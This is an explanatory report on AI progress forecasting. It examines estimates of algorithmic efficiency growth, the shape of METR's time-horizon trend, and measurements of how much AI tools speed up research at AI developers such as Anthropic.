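The three g's are the logarithmic growth rates of algorithmic efficiency, time horizon and training compute. The exponent γ measures how strongly the time horizon responds to compute. The estimate of γ comes from comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A single slope for both families accounted for 91% of the variation within them, and for 95% after adjusting for the larger models having too little data for their size. With this slope, ten times the compute multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8, and algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year.

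The test provides limited evidence. It covers only two model families, and the line levels off slightly at the top. The researchers inferred the Qwen models' time horizons from other benchmarks and measured the Llama models' time horizons less carefully than METR normally does.

| Estimate for language models | Basis | Gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Equation fitted to prediction errors | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
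| Ho and colleagues | Combined benchmarks and Llama families | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons, Llama and Qwen families | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 (95%) |
| Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI review | Judgement, including later stages of training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

Ho's guess is higher than the other central estimates partly because it includes post-training, the stages in which companies turn a text predictor into a useful assistant or teach it to reason. There is little public data on how much compute they use for these stages. Ho calls the overall evidence "pretty shoddy" and says his guess might change from day to day.

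The intervals may also be too narrow, because they leave out errors in the equations. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) points out that the 2024 study treats all developers as having equally good algorithms at any given date. In reality they differ, and a developer can decide how much data to use after seeing how good its algorithms are. If developers with better algorithms use less data, the fit understates the value of data and overstates algorithmic progress. If they use more, the errors are reversed. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 93% in the first case and 16.5% in the second.

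In experiments with fixed algorithms, the reducible part of a model's prediction error falls with the 0.37th power of the amount of data, while the 2024 study found a power of about 0.04. Based on this gap, Whitfill suggests as a first rough correction that the study overstated the exponential growth rate about ninefold, which would reduce threefold growth a year to about 13% a year. He adds that the two results could differ for many other reasons.

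### Gains that grow with the size of the training run

All these estimates assume that an innovation saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by retraining old designs. They started with a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and swapped its modern components for older ones. Most changes altered the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the innovations they tested, including the Transformer itself, reduced the compute needed 7.9-fold at this scale, less than the 21.7-fold reduction they would have given if their separate gains had multiplied.

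They then trained Transformers and LSTMs, the older networks that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The Transformer's compute advantage grew from about 8-fold at a low standard of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. They extrapolated these trends to about 10^22 FLOP, roughly the training compute of a typical notable model in 2023, though far less than that of the largest. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, which better balances network size and amount of data, reduces it by another factor of 3.7, and this gain also increases with scale. With smaller improvements included, the total gain from 2012 to 2023 is 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. For a training run of 10^16 FLOP, it is only about 20-fold, or 30% a year.

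If this is right, measured algorithmic progress can continue for years after the last invention because companies train larger models. The rate also depends on which old algorithm serves as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only part of the network for each word. The efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs with the same compute, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so the growth rate relative to those is zero.

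Cotra's forecast started from the algorithms of 2020, when the leading language models were already Transformers, so the 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs should not count against it. Dividing the total gain by 352 leaves less than tenfold by 2023, and some of that also came before 2020. By this accounting, Cotra's 30% was closer than the comparison with 200% suggests, although the total leaves out gains from better data and most gains from post-training.

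The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the scale of the paper's main conclusion, and extrapolating that far magnifies small errors in the slopes. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930-fold, twice the current figure. LSTMs might also scale better with more careful tuning, which researchers have spent years doing for Transformers.

### Gains from better data

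At the high estimate of tenfold a year, efficiency would have improved about a million-fold in the almost six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. The Epoch AI review points out that this is odd, because the two designs are fairly similar. Beren Millidge explains this in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* by arguing that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. GPT-2 learned from lightly filtered web pages. Companies now select and rewrite text, generate more of it with other models, and spend billions of dollars on data.

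In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained every combination from scratch, with up to 10^19 FLOP per run. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, six years of better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and six years of better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Multiplying these gains would give a 44-fold improvement, but the newest recipe and data together improved on the oldest pair by only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Gundlach and colleagues found the same kind of shortfall, so forecasters who add up the gains from individual innovations will tend to overstate the total.

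Patel and Han doubt that their result carries over to large models, in either direction. Careful filtering matters most when a network is small and has little spare capacity. Many of the model improvements made very large training runs possible, which does not benefit a small run. Most of their text collections were also selected from the same web archive, and selection can help only so much.

Better data also changes what the parameter measures. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. This looks like algorithmic progress only because the calculation leaves out the teacher's training compute. Distillation also reduces the compute needed for abilities that some model already has, which does not by itself bring a more capable model closer. And if a company chooses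 data that resembles the benchmarks, measured progress will exceed progress on other tasks.

Ho thinks both scale and data matter but is not convinced that either can account for the whole rate of algorithmic improvement. In the year before his review, models improved a lot even though training compute grew little. Better data explains that more easily than gains from scale do.

### What a better experiment would settle

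Forecasters have to choose among these quantities. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, needs to know how fast the compute required to run a model falls, because this determines how many automated researchers fit on a given number of chips. He combines four estimates that range from 9% to 3.2-fold a year. The lowest counts only gains that do not depend on scale. He gives half the weight to the highest, which comes from the falling price of running models that reach a fixed score on a science test. His combined estimate is 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. In his model of whether AI research could keep accelerating on fixed hardware, learning this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together.

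For training, the obvious next step is to repeat the retraining experiments at larger scales. Researchers could train a 2019 recipe and a 2025 recipe, each on old and new data, at every power of ten from 10^20 to 10^24 FLOP. These 20 runs need about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP. At 10^18 FLOP per dollar, which lies between the superforecasters' and Cotra's figures for the mid-2020s, they would cost about $4 million. Tuning each recipe at each size and repeating runs to average out chance might multiply that by ten. Extending the runs to 10^26 FLOP, close to the largest recent training runs, would multiply it by another hundred.

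Such an experiment would show whether the savings grow with scale and how much of them comes from data. The experimenters would also set the compute themselves, which would remove the problem of developers choosing their own. However, the old recipes might fail outright in the larger runs, and the gain would then have no definite value. Patel and Han's version of GPT-3 was already unstable on one of their text collections, and their 2019 collection has only about nine billion tokens (words or pieces of words), far too few for a run of 10^24 FLOP.

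The answer would still depend on which benchmarks were chosen, and it would cover only published methods. Companies keep their best methods secret, including most of what they do in post-training.

Retraining old recipes would not show what made people discover the new ones either. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the compute available for experiments sets the pace of discovery, so their model rules out any acceleration by automated researchers on fixed hardware. In their model, halving the growth of compute also halves the rate of algorithmic progress. In other models, research labour can keep algorithms improving. The record from 2019 to 2025 fits both kinds of model because compute grew steadily over that period. The Llama and Qwen comparison doesn't help distinguish them, because it only shows the effect of compute when algorithms stay the same. OpenAI's spending projections imply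 that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. Under Whitfill and colleagues' assumption, AI would then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. If algorithms keep improving at the same rate during such a slowdown, that would be evidence against the assumption.

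## Whether the length of tasks AI can do grows exponentially or faster

Since 2019, the time horizons of the best AI models have doubled every few months. Growth is exponential if each doubling takes as long as the last, and faster than exponential if each takes less time, in which case time horizons could go from days to centuries within a few years. The AI Futures Model's forecast for the Automated Coder depends on which kind of growth continues and on how long a time horizon it requires.

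### How METR measures a time horizon

In early 2026, METR's suite had 228 software tasks, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR first times software engineers on each task, typically over about four attempts, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It has no valid human time for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data.

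Each AI then attempts the tasks, usually eight times each, and the program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. The time the AI takes does not count. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the next step is to fit a logistic curve for each AI. The curve gives the probability p that the AI succeeds at a task that takes people a time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The exponent β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β).

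For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the 50% time horizon h was about 12 hours and β was about 0.6. The curve gives this model a 98% chance of success on a task that takes a person one minute, 82% on a one-hour task and 40% on a 24-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is about 70 minutes, a tenth of h. Both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, so they are not independent measurements. As METR pointed out in January 2026, an AI that improves only on very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% time horizon, because the fitted curve becomes flatter.

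Finally, METR plots the time horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on this plot. The earlier steps do not use the release dates, so the method does not force the points onto a straight line.

### The factor between one doubling and the next

The AI Futures Model has a parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling of task length is than the one before. At 1, every doubling takes the same growth in effective compute. At 0.9, each takes 10% less than the last, and above 1 each takes more. If effective compute grows at a steady rate, the time between doublings changes by the same factor.

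Suppose the time horizon is now 12 hours and the next doubling takes four months.

| Doublings | Time horizon | Months needed at 1 | Months needed at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 hours | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 48 hours | 8 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 96 hours | 12 | 10.8 |
| 10 | 6 working years | 40 | 26 |
| 20 | 6,000 working years | 80 | 35 |

If the first doubling of the time horizon takes 4 months and each later one takes 0.9 times as long as the one before, three doublings finish only five weeks sooner than if each took 4 months. But the total time for n doublings is then 4 · (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 months, which never exceeds 40, so the time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. With a ratio of 0.95 this takes 80 months, and with a ratio of 1 it never happens.

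This explains why Kwa's dates for the Automated Coder range so widely, from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo has given less extreme dates for purely exponential growth, 2034 or, if time horizons double every four months, 2030. So forecasters who agree that growth is exponential can still disagree by four years because they measure its speed over different periods.

Even with the factor at 1, doublings can come sooner in the full model because automated research speeds up the growth of effective compute.

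### Why doublings might get easier

The main argument for a factor below 1 is that an AI that does better than people at software tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals never becomes infinite, so if such an AI ever arrives, the doublings must have sped up before then.

The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish when the speed-up begins. Growth could stay exponential up to a time horizon of a year and speed up only after that. Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded in 2025 that the case is much stronger for long tasks. They thought going from one day to ten days would probably be far harder than going from 100 years to 1,000 years, but they were less sure it would be harder than going from one week to ten weeks. Some simulations in their *AI 2027* model therefore started the speed-up late.

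One intuition for faster-than-exponential growth is that a person who can manage a ten-year project needs few new skills to manage a twenty-year one. But a task can also take people a long time because it is hard. Proving a difficult theorem, for example, may take a year without being a series of easy steps. If the longest tasks are mostly of this kind, each doubling of task length could be harder than the last.

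Another version of the argument is that people also fail more often on longer tasks. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that a fixed success rate such as 50% therefore understates progress towards human level. An AI does not have to complete half of all century-long projects to match people, because people would not complete half of them either. The alternative is to find the task length at which an AI's success rate falls below the human one. If the AI's success rate declines less steeply with task length, it may never fall below the human rate. As the two curves become equally steep, the point where they cross moves towards infinity, so a small change in slope can produce a figure like the one in the title, which is more than 800,000 years.

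The post estimated that AI would reach human level on METR's tasks in early 2026 based on METR's human data, and in late 2026 based on a stronger human baseline. The author took this small difference as a sign that the result was robust, but agreed that METR needs better human data. METR timed people to measure how long tasks take, not how often people fail. An engineer who gives up after an hour because the pay isn't worth it also counts as a failure.

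### Many curves through the same points

The timeline model behind *AI 2027* gave a 45% probability to faster-than-exponential growth even without any help from AI in research. In 2025 a critic who writes as titotal objected that no data supported this part of the model and that the choice of curve was arbitrary. Many curves pass close to the same few data points, so someone who sets the parameters by hand can get very different forecasts.

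Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary and that ideally they would have spread their probability over several curves. They also dropped one of their arguments for faster-than-exponential growth, admitted that a graph they had circulated did not represent the model's typical run, and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They still found titotal's alternative curve less plausible than their own. They wrote that they would have welcomed more testing against data, but that it was not feasible for a model that included everything they thought relevant.

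Later work supports titotal on the statistics. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth curves to METR's data. The four did almost equally well on a standard measure of how accurately a model predicts data it has not seen. They matched closely over the past but gave very different forecasts. The data don't single out the plain exponential either, and a modeller who leaves the parameter out is still assuming that curve, because omitting the parameter is equivalent to setting it to 1.

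In the example with a four-month doubling time, the time horizon after six months is only 3% higher at a factor of 0.9 than at a factor of 1. It is 31% higher after a year, 2.3 times as high after 18 months and 6.5 times as high after two years. METR's intervals often run from half the estimate to twice the estimate, so a single model's result could hardly distinguish the two cases in under a year and a half. Results from many models would distinguish them sooner, provided that nothing else changed the speed of progress.

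Past data should help as well, since a factor of 0.9 would have shortened earlier doublings too. GPT-4's time horizon was about four minutes and Claude Opus 4.6's is 12 hours, a difference of seven and a half doublings. At 0.9, the doubling time should have fallen by about 55% over that span. Something like this did happen. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. But a single speed-up around 2024 would produce much the same data.

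### A change of pace in 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared these possibilities by fitting eight curves to each of four measures of ability: METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, Epoch AI's index of general capabilities, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and one based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to some date, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added the next data point and repeated the process.

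On three of the four measures, progress had clearly sped up since 2023. The best predictions came from two straight lines, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which first appeared in 2024 and write out long reasoning before they answer. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep.

For time horizons, two straight lines mean exponential growth at one rate, then at a faster one. On this reading the factor is 1, and forecasters should extrapolate the recent rate. But several curves that keep accelerating predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate precisely. This is unsurprising because the test looks only six months ahead, and factors of 0.9 and 1 give nearly the same forecast over such a short time.

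WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line fitted its results best. It allows models only five attempts to submit working code and gives them no outside tools. Companies have not focused on training models for such conditions, which may be why progress did not accelerate. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in the trend.

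*WeirdML Time Horizons* converts the same benchmark into hours of human work, using a language model's estimates of how long people would need. The time horizon rises from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.8 months (interval 3.8 to 5.8). Doublings took just under four months on average between GPT-4 in June 2023 and OpenAI's first reasoning model in September 2024, then six and a half months on average until February 2026. These averages depend on only three models, but they give no sign that doublings are getting easier.

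The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. This suits reinforcement learning, which turned language models into reasoning models by rewarding correct results. *METR Time Horizons* proposes that this method has sped up growth only temporarily. When METR updated its estimates in January 2026, the post calculated that growth had gone from 3.3-fold to tenfold a year. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable fraction of compute spending.

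If a hypothetical company raises the share of its training compute that goes to reinforcement learning from 1% to 50%, its reinforcement learning compute grows fiftyfold if total training compute stays the same, and by more if the total grows. The share can then at most double. After that, reinforcement learning compute can grow only as fast as the total.

The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. That month METR published a new version of its measurements, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which again works out at tenfold a year. This counts against the idea that the boost would be over by late 2026, though the prediction covers another year. The result doesn't support a factor of 0.9 either, because the doubling time had already been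 about four months, and the difference between 4 and 3.6 is well within the margin of error.

The new version also included work that depends on judgement. AI models designed evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who doubts that benchmark gains carry over quickly to other work, was not surprised. AI research needs judgement as well as skill at tasks with checkable answers, so the trend for those tasks may be the wrong one to extrapolate, whether or not it is exponential.

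A third possible cause of faster growth is AI's own contribution to research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's November assessment of Anthropic found capabilities advancing at about twice the earlier rate, with an interval from 1.3 to 3, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. If so, a forecaster who infers a factor of 0.9 from shortening doubling times and then adds automated research as a separate effect counts the same acceleration twice.

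The fastest gains now occur on harder tasks than they used to. *CurveShift* (2026) shows that steady progress produces this pattern by itself, so it isn't evidence of acceleration either. Suppose an AI succeeds at a hard task 5% of the time. On a logistic curve, three equal steps in ability can raise this to 13%, 28% and 51%. The gains grow because success rates change slowly near 0% and 100% and quickly in the middle. When the paper fitted a model in which a single ability rises steadily, most of the apparent shift toward harder tasks in METR's data disappeared.

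### How exact the time horizons are

The strongest models matter most for the shape of the curve, and METR can measure them least precisely. A commenter on *how to game the metr plot* quoted a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR reported that it then enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31.

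The suite was soon too easy again. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written after Cotra joined METR, reported an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Depending on where in that interval the model's true time horizon lay, progress since Opus 4.5's central estimate could have been anywhere from almost nothing to nearly four doublings.

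In March 2026 Alexander Barry of METR tested how much the results depend on choices in the analysis. He did so because a mistake in METR's calculation had raised recent 50% time horizons by up to a quarter. Most of the reasonable alternatives he tried lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models, and several raised their 80% time horizons.

| Change to the analysis | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
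|---|---|---|
| A different curve in place of the logistic | Down by up to 35% | Up by up to 100% |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | Down 40% for Claude Opus 4.6, similar for most others | Lower for most recent models |
| Allowing for errors in the human times | Down perhaps 30% (0% to 60%) | Up perhaps 20% (0% to 50%) |
| Counting no task as longer than 8 hours | Down 10% to 15% | Little change |

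In one test, Barry changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. This made its performance strictly better, but its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve gives almost no probability to failures on very easy tasks, so even a few such failures flatten it and extend its tail toward longer tasks, where no task over 30 hours constrains it.

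Even so, most of these changes stay inside METR's published intervals, and Barry thought the choice of tasks added more uncertainty than the analysis did. A 40% cut is about three-quarters of a doubling, or three months of progress at the recent pace. The 80% time horizon is less certain, because it changes by about a factor of ten under Moss's model, which allows some tasks to be harder for an AI than their length suggests. Forecasters who count a job as automated only when AI can do it reliably are therefore extrapolating from the less certain of the two measurements.

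Estimates of how fast time horizons grow are more robust than estimates of the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (November 2026), ErnestScribbler recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, which METR treats as exact. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every time horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down. Including people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that multiplies all time horizons by the same number doesn't change the doubling time. It only changes when AI reaches a given time horizon, by about four months for a factor of 2.3 at the recent pace.

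An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend line. For example, METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger engineers, though ErnestScribbler had no data to test this. If it did, less exceptional engineers would have taken longer on those tasks, so the best models' time horizons should be higher than measured. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the time horizon doubled about every 4.7 months. If Opus 4.6's true time horizon were twice as high and GPT-4's were correct, the doubling time would be 4.1 months. An error that kept growing with task length could look just like a factor below 1.

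### Tasks longer than anyone has tested

Nguyen and Fithian asked whether each doubling of an AI's time horizon reflects the same improvement. They fitted a flexible curve relating the time a task takes humans to its difficulty for AI, and their model predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's approach did on all twelve of their measures. Difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. An AI whose time horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold.

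Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's ability on a scale that isn't converted back into human time. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to the logarithms of METR's time horizons. The exponential trend therefore combines a steady rise in ability with tasks that happen to get harder by a constant amount each time their length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the trend, but they see no reason why difficulty should keep rising this way for tasks longer than 30 hours.

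If difficulty levels off for tasks that take weeks, as it does for tasks that take between 2 and 30 minutes, time horizons will rise sharply without any acceleration in ability. If difficulty rises more steeply, time horizons will stall. Lifland and Kokotajlo's intuition about century-long projects amounts to a guess that difficulty levels off eventually. METR could test part of that range by building month-long tasks and paying people to do them, but each successful human attempt would cost a month's salary. Nobody could collect human completion times for tasks that take decades.

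A related question is whether an AI becomes more likely to fail the longer it works on a task. If its chance of going wrong is the same in every hour, halving that chance doubles the length of task it can complete with 50% success. Long tasks are harder than this implies if mistakes accumulate, and easier if the AI notices and fixes them. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) proves that the usual logistic time-horizon curves cannot rule out a rising chance of failure within tasks, however precisely METR measures them. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own failure rate, can produce the same curve. Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish between these explanations.

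Time horizons in everyday work may also behave differently. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may arise because Naam had to estimate these models' METR time horizons from another index. At the recent pace, a constant gap of this size would delay any given time horizon by about a year and a half without changing the curve's shape. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolations from June to October 2026, which would change the shape if it continued, but those four months cover little more than one doubling on METR's trend.

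## How much AI already speeds up AI research

The timeline models with a feedback loop need a value for how much AI helps with research today. Published estimates range from a slowdown to a twelvefold gain, largely because people have measured different things.

Suppose a researcher spends four hours of an eight-hour day writing code, and AI lets her write it four times as fast, a coding uplift of 4. If she does the same mix of work as before, she finishes in five hours what used to take eight, so her labour uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up her research work as a whole, is 1.6. If she keeps coding for four hours a day, she produces four times as much code, but she reads and thinks no faster, and some of the extra code is probably not very useful. Her employer can't tell from these numbers alone how much sooner it will have a better model, because that also depends on how many experiments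 its chips can run, how many people it hires and how much compute it puts into training. Acceleration is the factor by which overall progress is faster than in an earlier period, whatever the cause.

In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, defines labour uplift using a hypothetical trade. A company gives up all AI assistance, and in return its technical staff do everything four times as fast, including meetings. If the company has no preference either way, its labour uplift is 4. Hiring four times as many people would help less than this speedup, because they would have to coordinate and wait for each other's results.

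### Trials and surveys

From February to June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on real programming tasks and could use AI on a randomly chosen subset. AI slowed them down by about 20%, although they thought it had sped them up by about 20%. Models have improved so much since then that the measured slowdown is out of date. The misjudgement still matters because most of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up.

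METR started a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR no longer trusted the results by February 2026. More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up, and developers who ran several AI agents at once could not reliably report how long each task took.

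The refusals probably bias the result downwards, possibly by a lot. If AI made half of all developers three times as fast and the other half 1.2 times as fast, the average uplift (the geometric mean) would be 1.9. If four-fifths of the first group then refused to work without AI, the average among the remaining developers would be 1.4. Trials of this kind therefore become harder to run and more likely to understate AI's effect as AI gets more useful.

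Surveys avoid this problem, but they rely on people to judge their own productivity accurately. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported that AI had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. METR had expected this difference, because people who can write code quickly also write code they would otherwise have skipped. Answering the same question about both dates, respondents put the gain in value at a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026. The trial found a slowdown over a period that included March 2025. The trial and the survey covered different people, so both results could be right, but it seems more likely that the respondents overestimated the gain.

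Anthropic has surveyed its own staff several times. In *wunan's Shortform*, wunan quoted a system card, published with one of Anthropic's models, in which heavy users reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3. wunan suspected that these numbers were inflated. By March 2026, the median answer in a staff survey was 4. In October, staff answering informal emoji polls on Slack said that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times as fast at their own work.

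Anthropic asked different people different questions, so these results should not be read as a rising series. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. It concluded that the results were little evidence about risk, and it also treated the Slack polls as very loose evidence. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's true labour uplift was 4.

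### From eight times the code to a labour uplift

Code output is easier to count than productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic added that this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

Kwa (2026) tried to work out how large a labour uplift the eightfold rise implies. His simplest model multiplies powers of two inputs, code and everything else that a researcher does. If AI helps only with code, then

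U = M^s

where U is the labour uplift, M is the factor by which code output has grown, and s is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. With M at 8 and s at one half, U is the square root of 8, or 2.8.

Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. The same formula gives 1.9 if researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, and 4.3 if they used to spend 70%.

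The formula also makes an assumption about how easily code can substitute for other work. More code might be nearly useless without more ideas, or it might replace other work. Kwa varied this assumption and found that the labour uplift hardly changed.

| Elasticity of substitution between code and other work | Coding uplift needed for 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
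|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.1 |

At a low elasticity, other work is the bottleneck, so researchers spend less time coding. Their code output can grow eightfold only if AI has made coding far more than eight times as fast, and they gain a lot of time for everything else. At a high elasticity, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a modest coding uplift is enough. The two effects almost cancel when M is near 7.4, so Kwa was lucky that the figure was 8. The coding uplift, however, could be anything from about 4 to more than 20. Anthropic could narrow this range by measuring the share of time its researchers now spend coding. Kwa thinks that share is more than 17%, which would rule out the first row.

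In another version of the model, AI speeds up routine code much more than critical code. This lowers the labour uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7.

The larger doubt is whether a line of code still accomplishes as much as it used to. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers did tasks both with and without AI, and they wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it, with a central estimate of 1.83. If AI makes code 1.83 times as long, Anthropic's real output has grown 4.4-fold, and the labour uplift falls to about 2. But code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. AI was already writing most of the code when this rise began, so Kwa doubts that longer code explains much of it. Researchers may also be writing code that adds little to their research, or coding more because they now enjoy it more.

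The model assumes that AI helps researchers only with code, which lowers the estimate. If AI also makes their other work 1.3 times as fast, the estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's own central estimate is a labour uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though he notes that others at METR disagree.

Even a labour uplift of 2.8 would not make research 2.8 times as fast, because experiments also need compute. Greenblatt has suggested that research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. By that formula, a labour uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling its speed takes an uplift of 3.5. So Kwa's estimate is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had not come close to doubling the pace of its progress.

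### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined internal records and held about fifteen interviews. The records covered benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

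Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of general capabilities, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR plotted each model's score against a date, which for unreleased models was the day most Anthropic employees got access. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, so Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

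| Analysis of the index | Growth since October 2025 relative to earlier growth |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how hard the benchmark tasks are relative to each other. When METR varied the assumption about difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Time horizons have much the same weakness.

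METR offered two explanations for the figure of 1.4. Anthropic's index may have scored its older models too low, which would exaggerate the later growth and lower the estimate of acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would be a reason to keep the higher figure. A slow period at Anthropic before October 2025 could also make the later growth look more impressive than it is.

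Critics also asked whether progress sped up or just jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that this model belonged to a new, larger class and may have used more training compute than the trend would predict. If so, later models could fall back to a slower pace. Mowshowitz thinks a single jump could explain the data from public models alone, but not the data that includes unreleased ones. He puts the estimate at about 1.7 without Anthropic's recent internal models and 1.9 with them.

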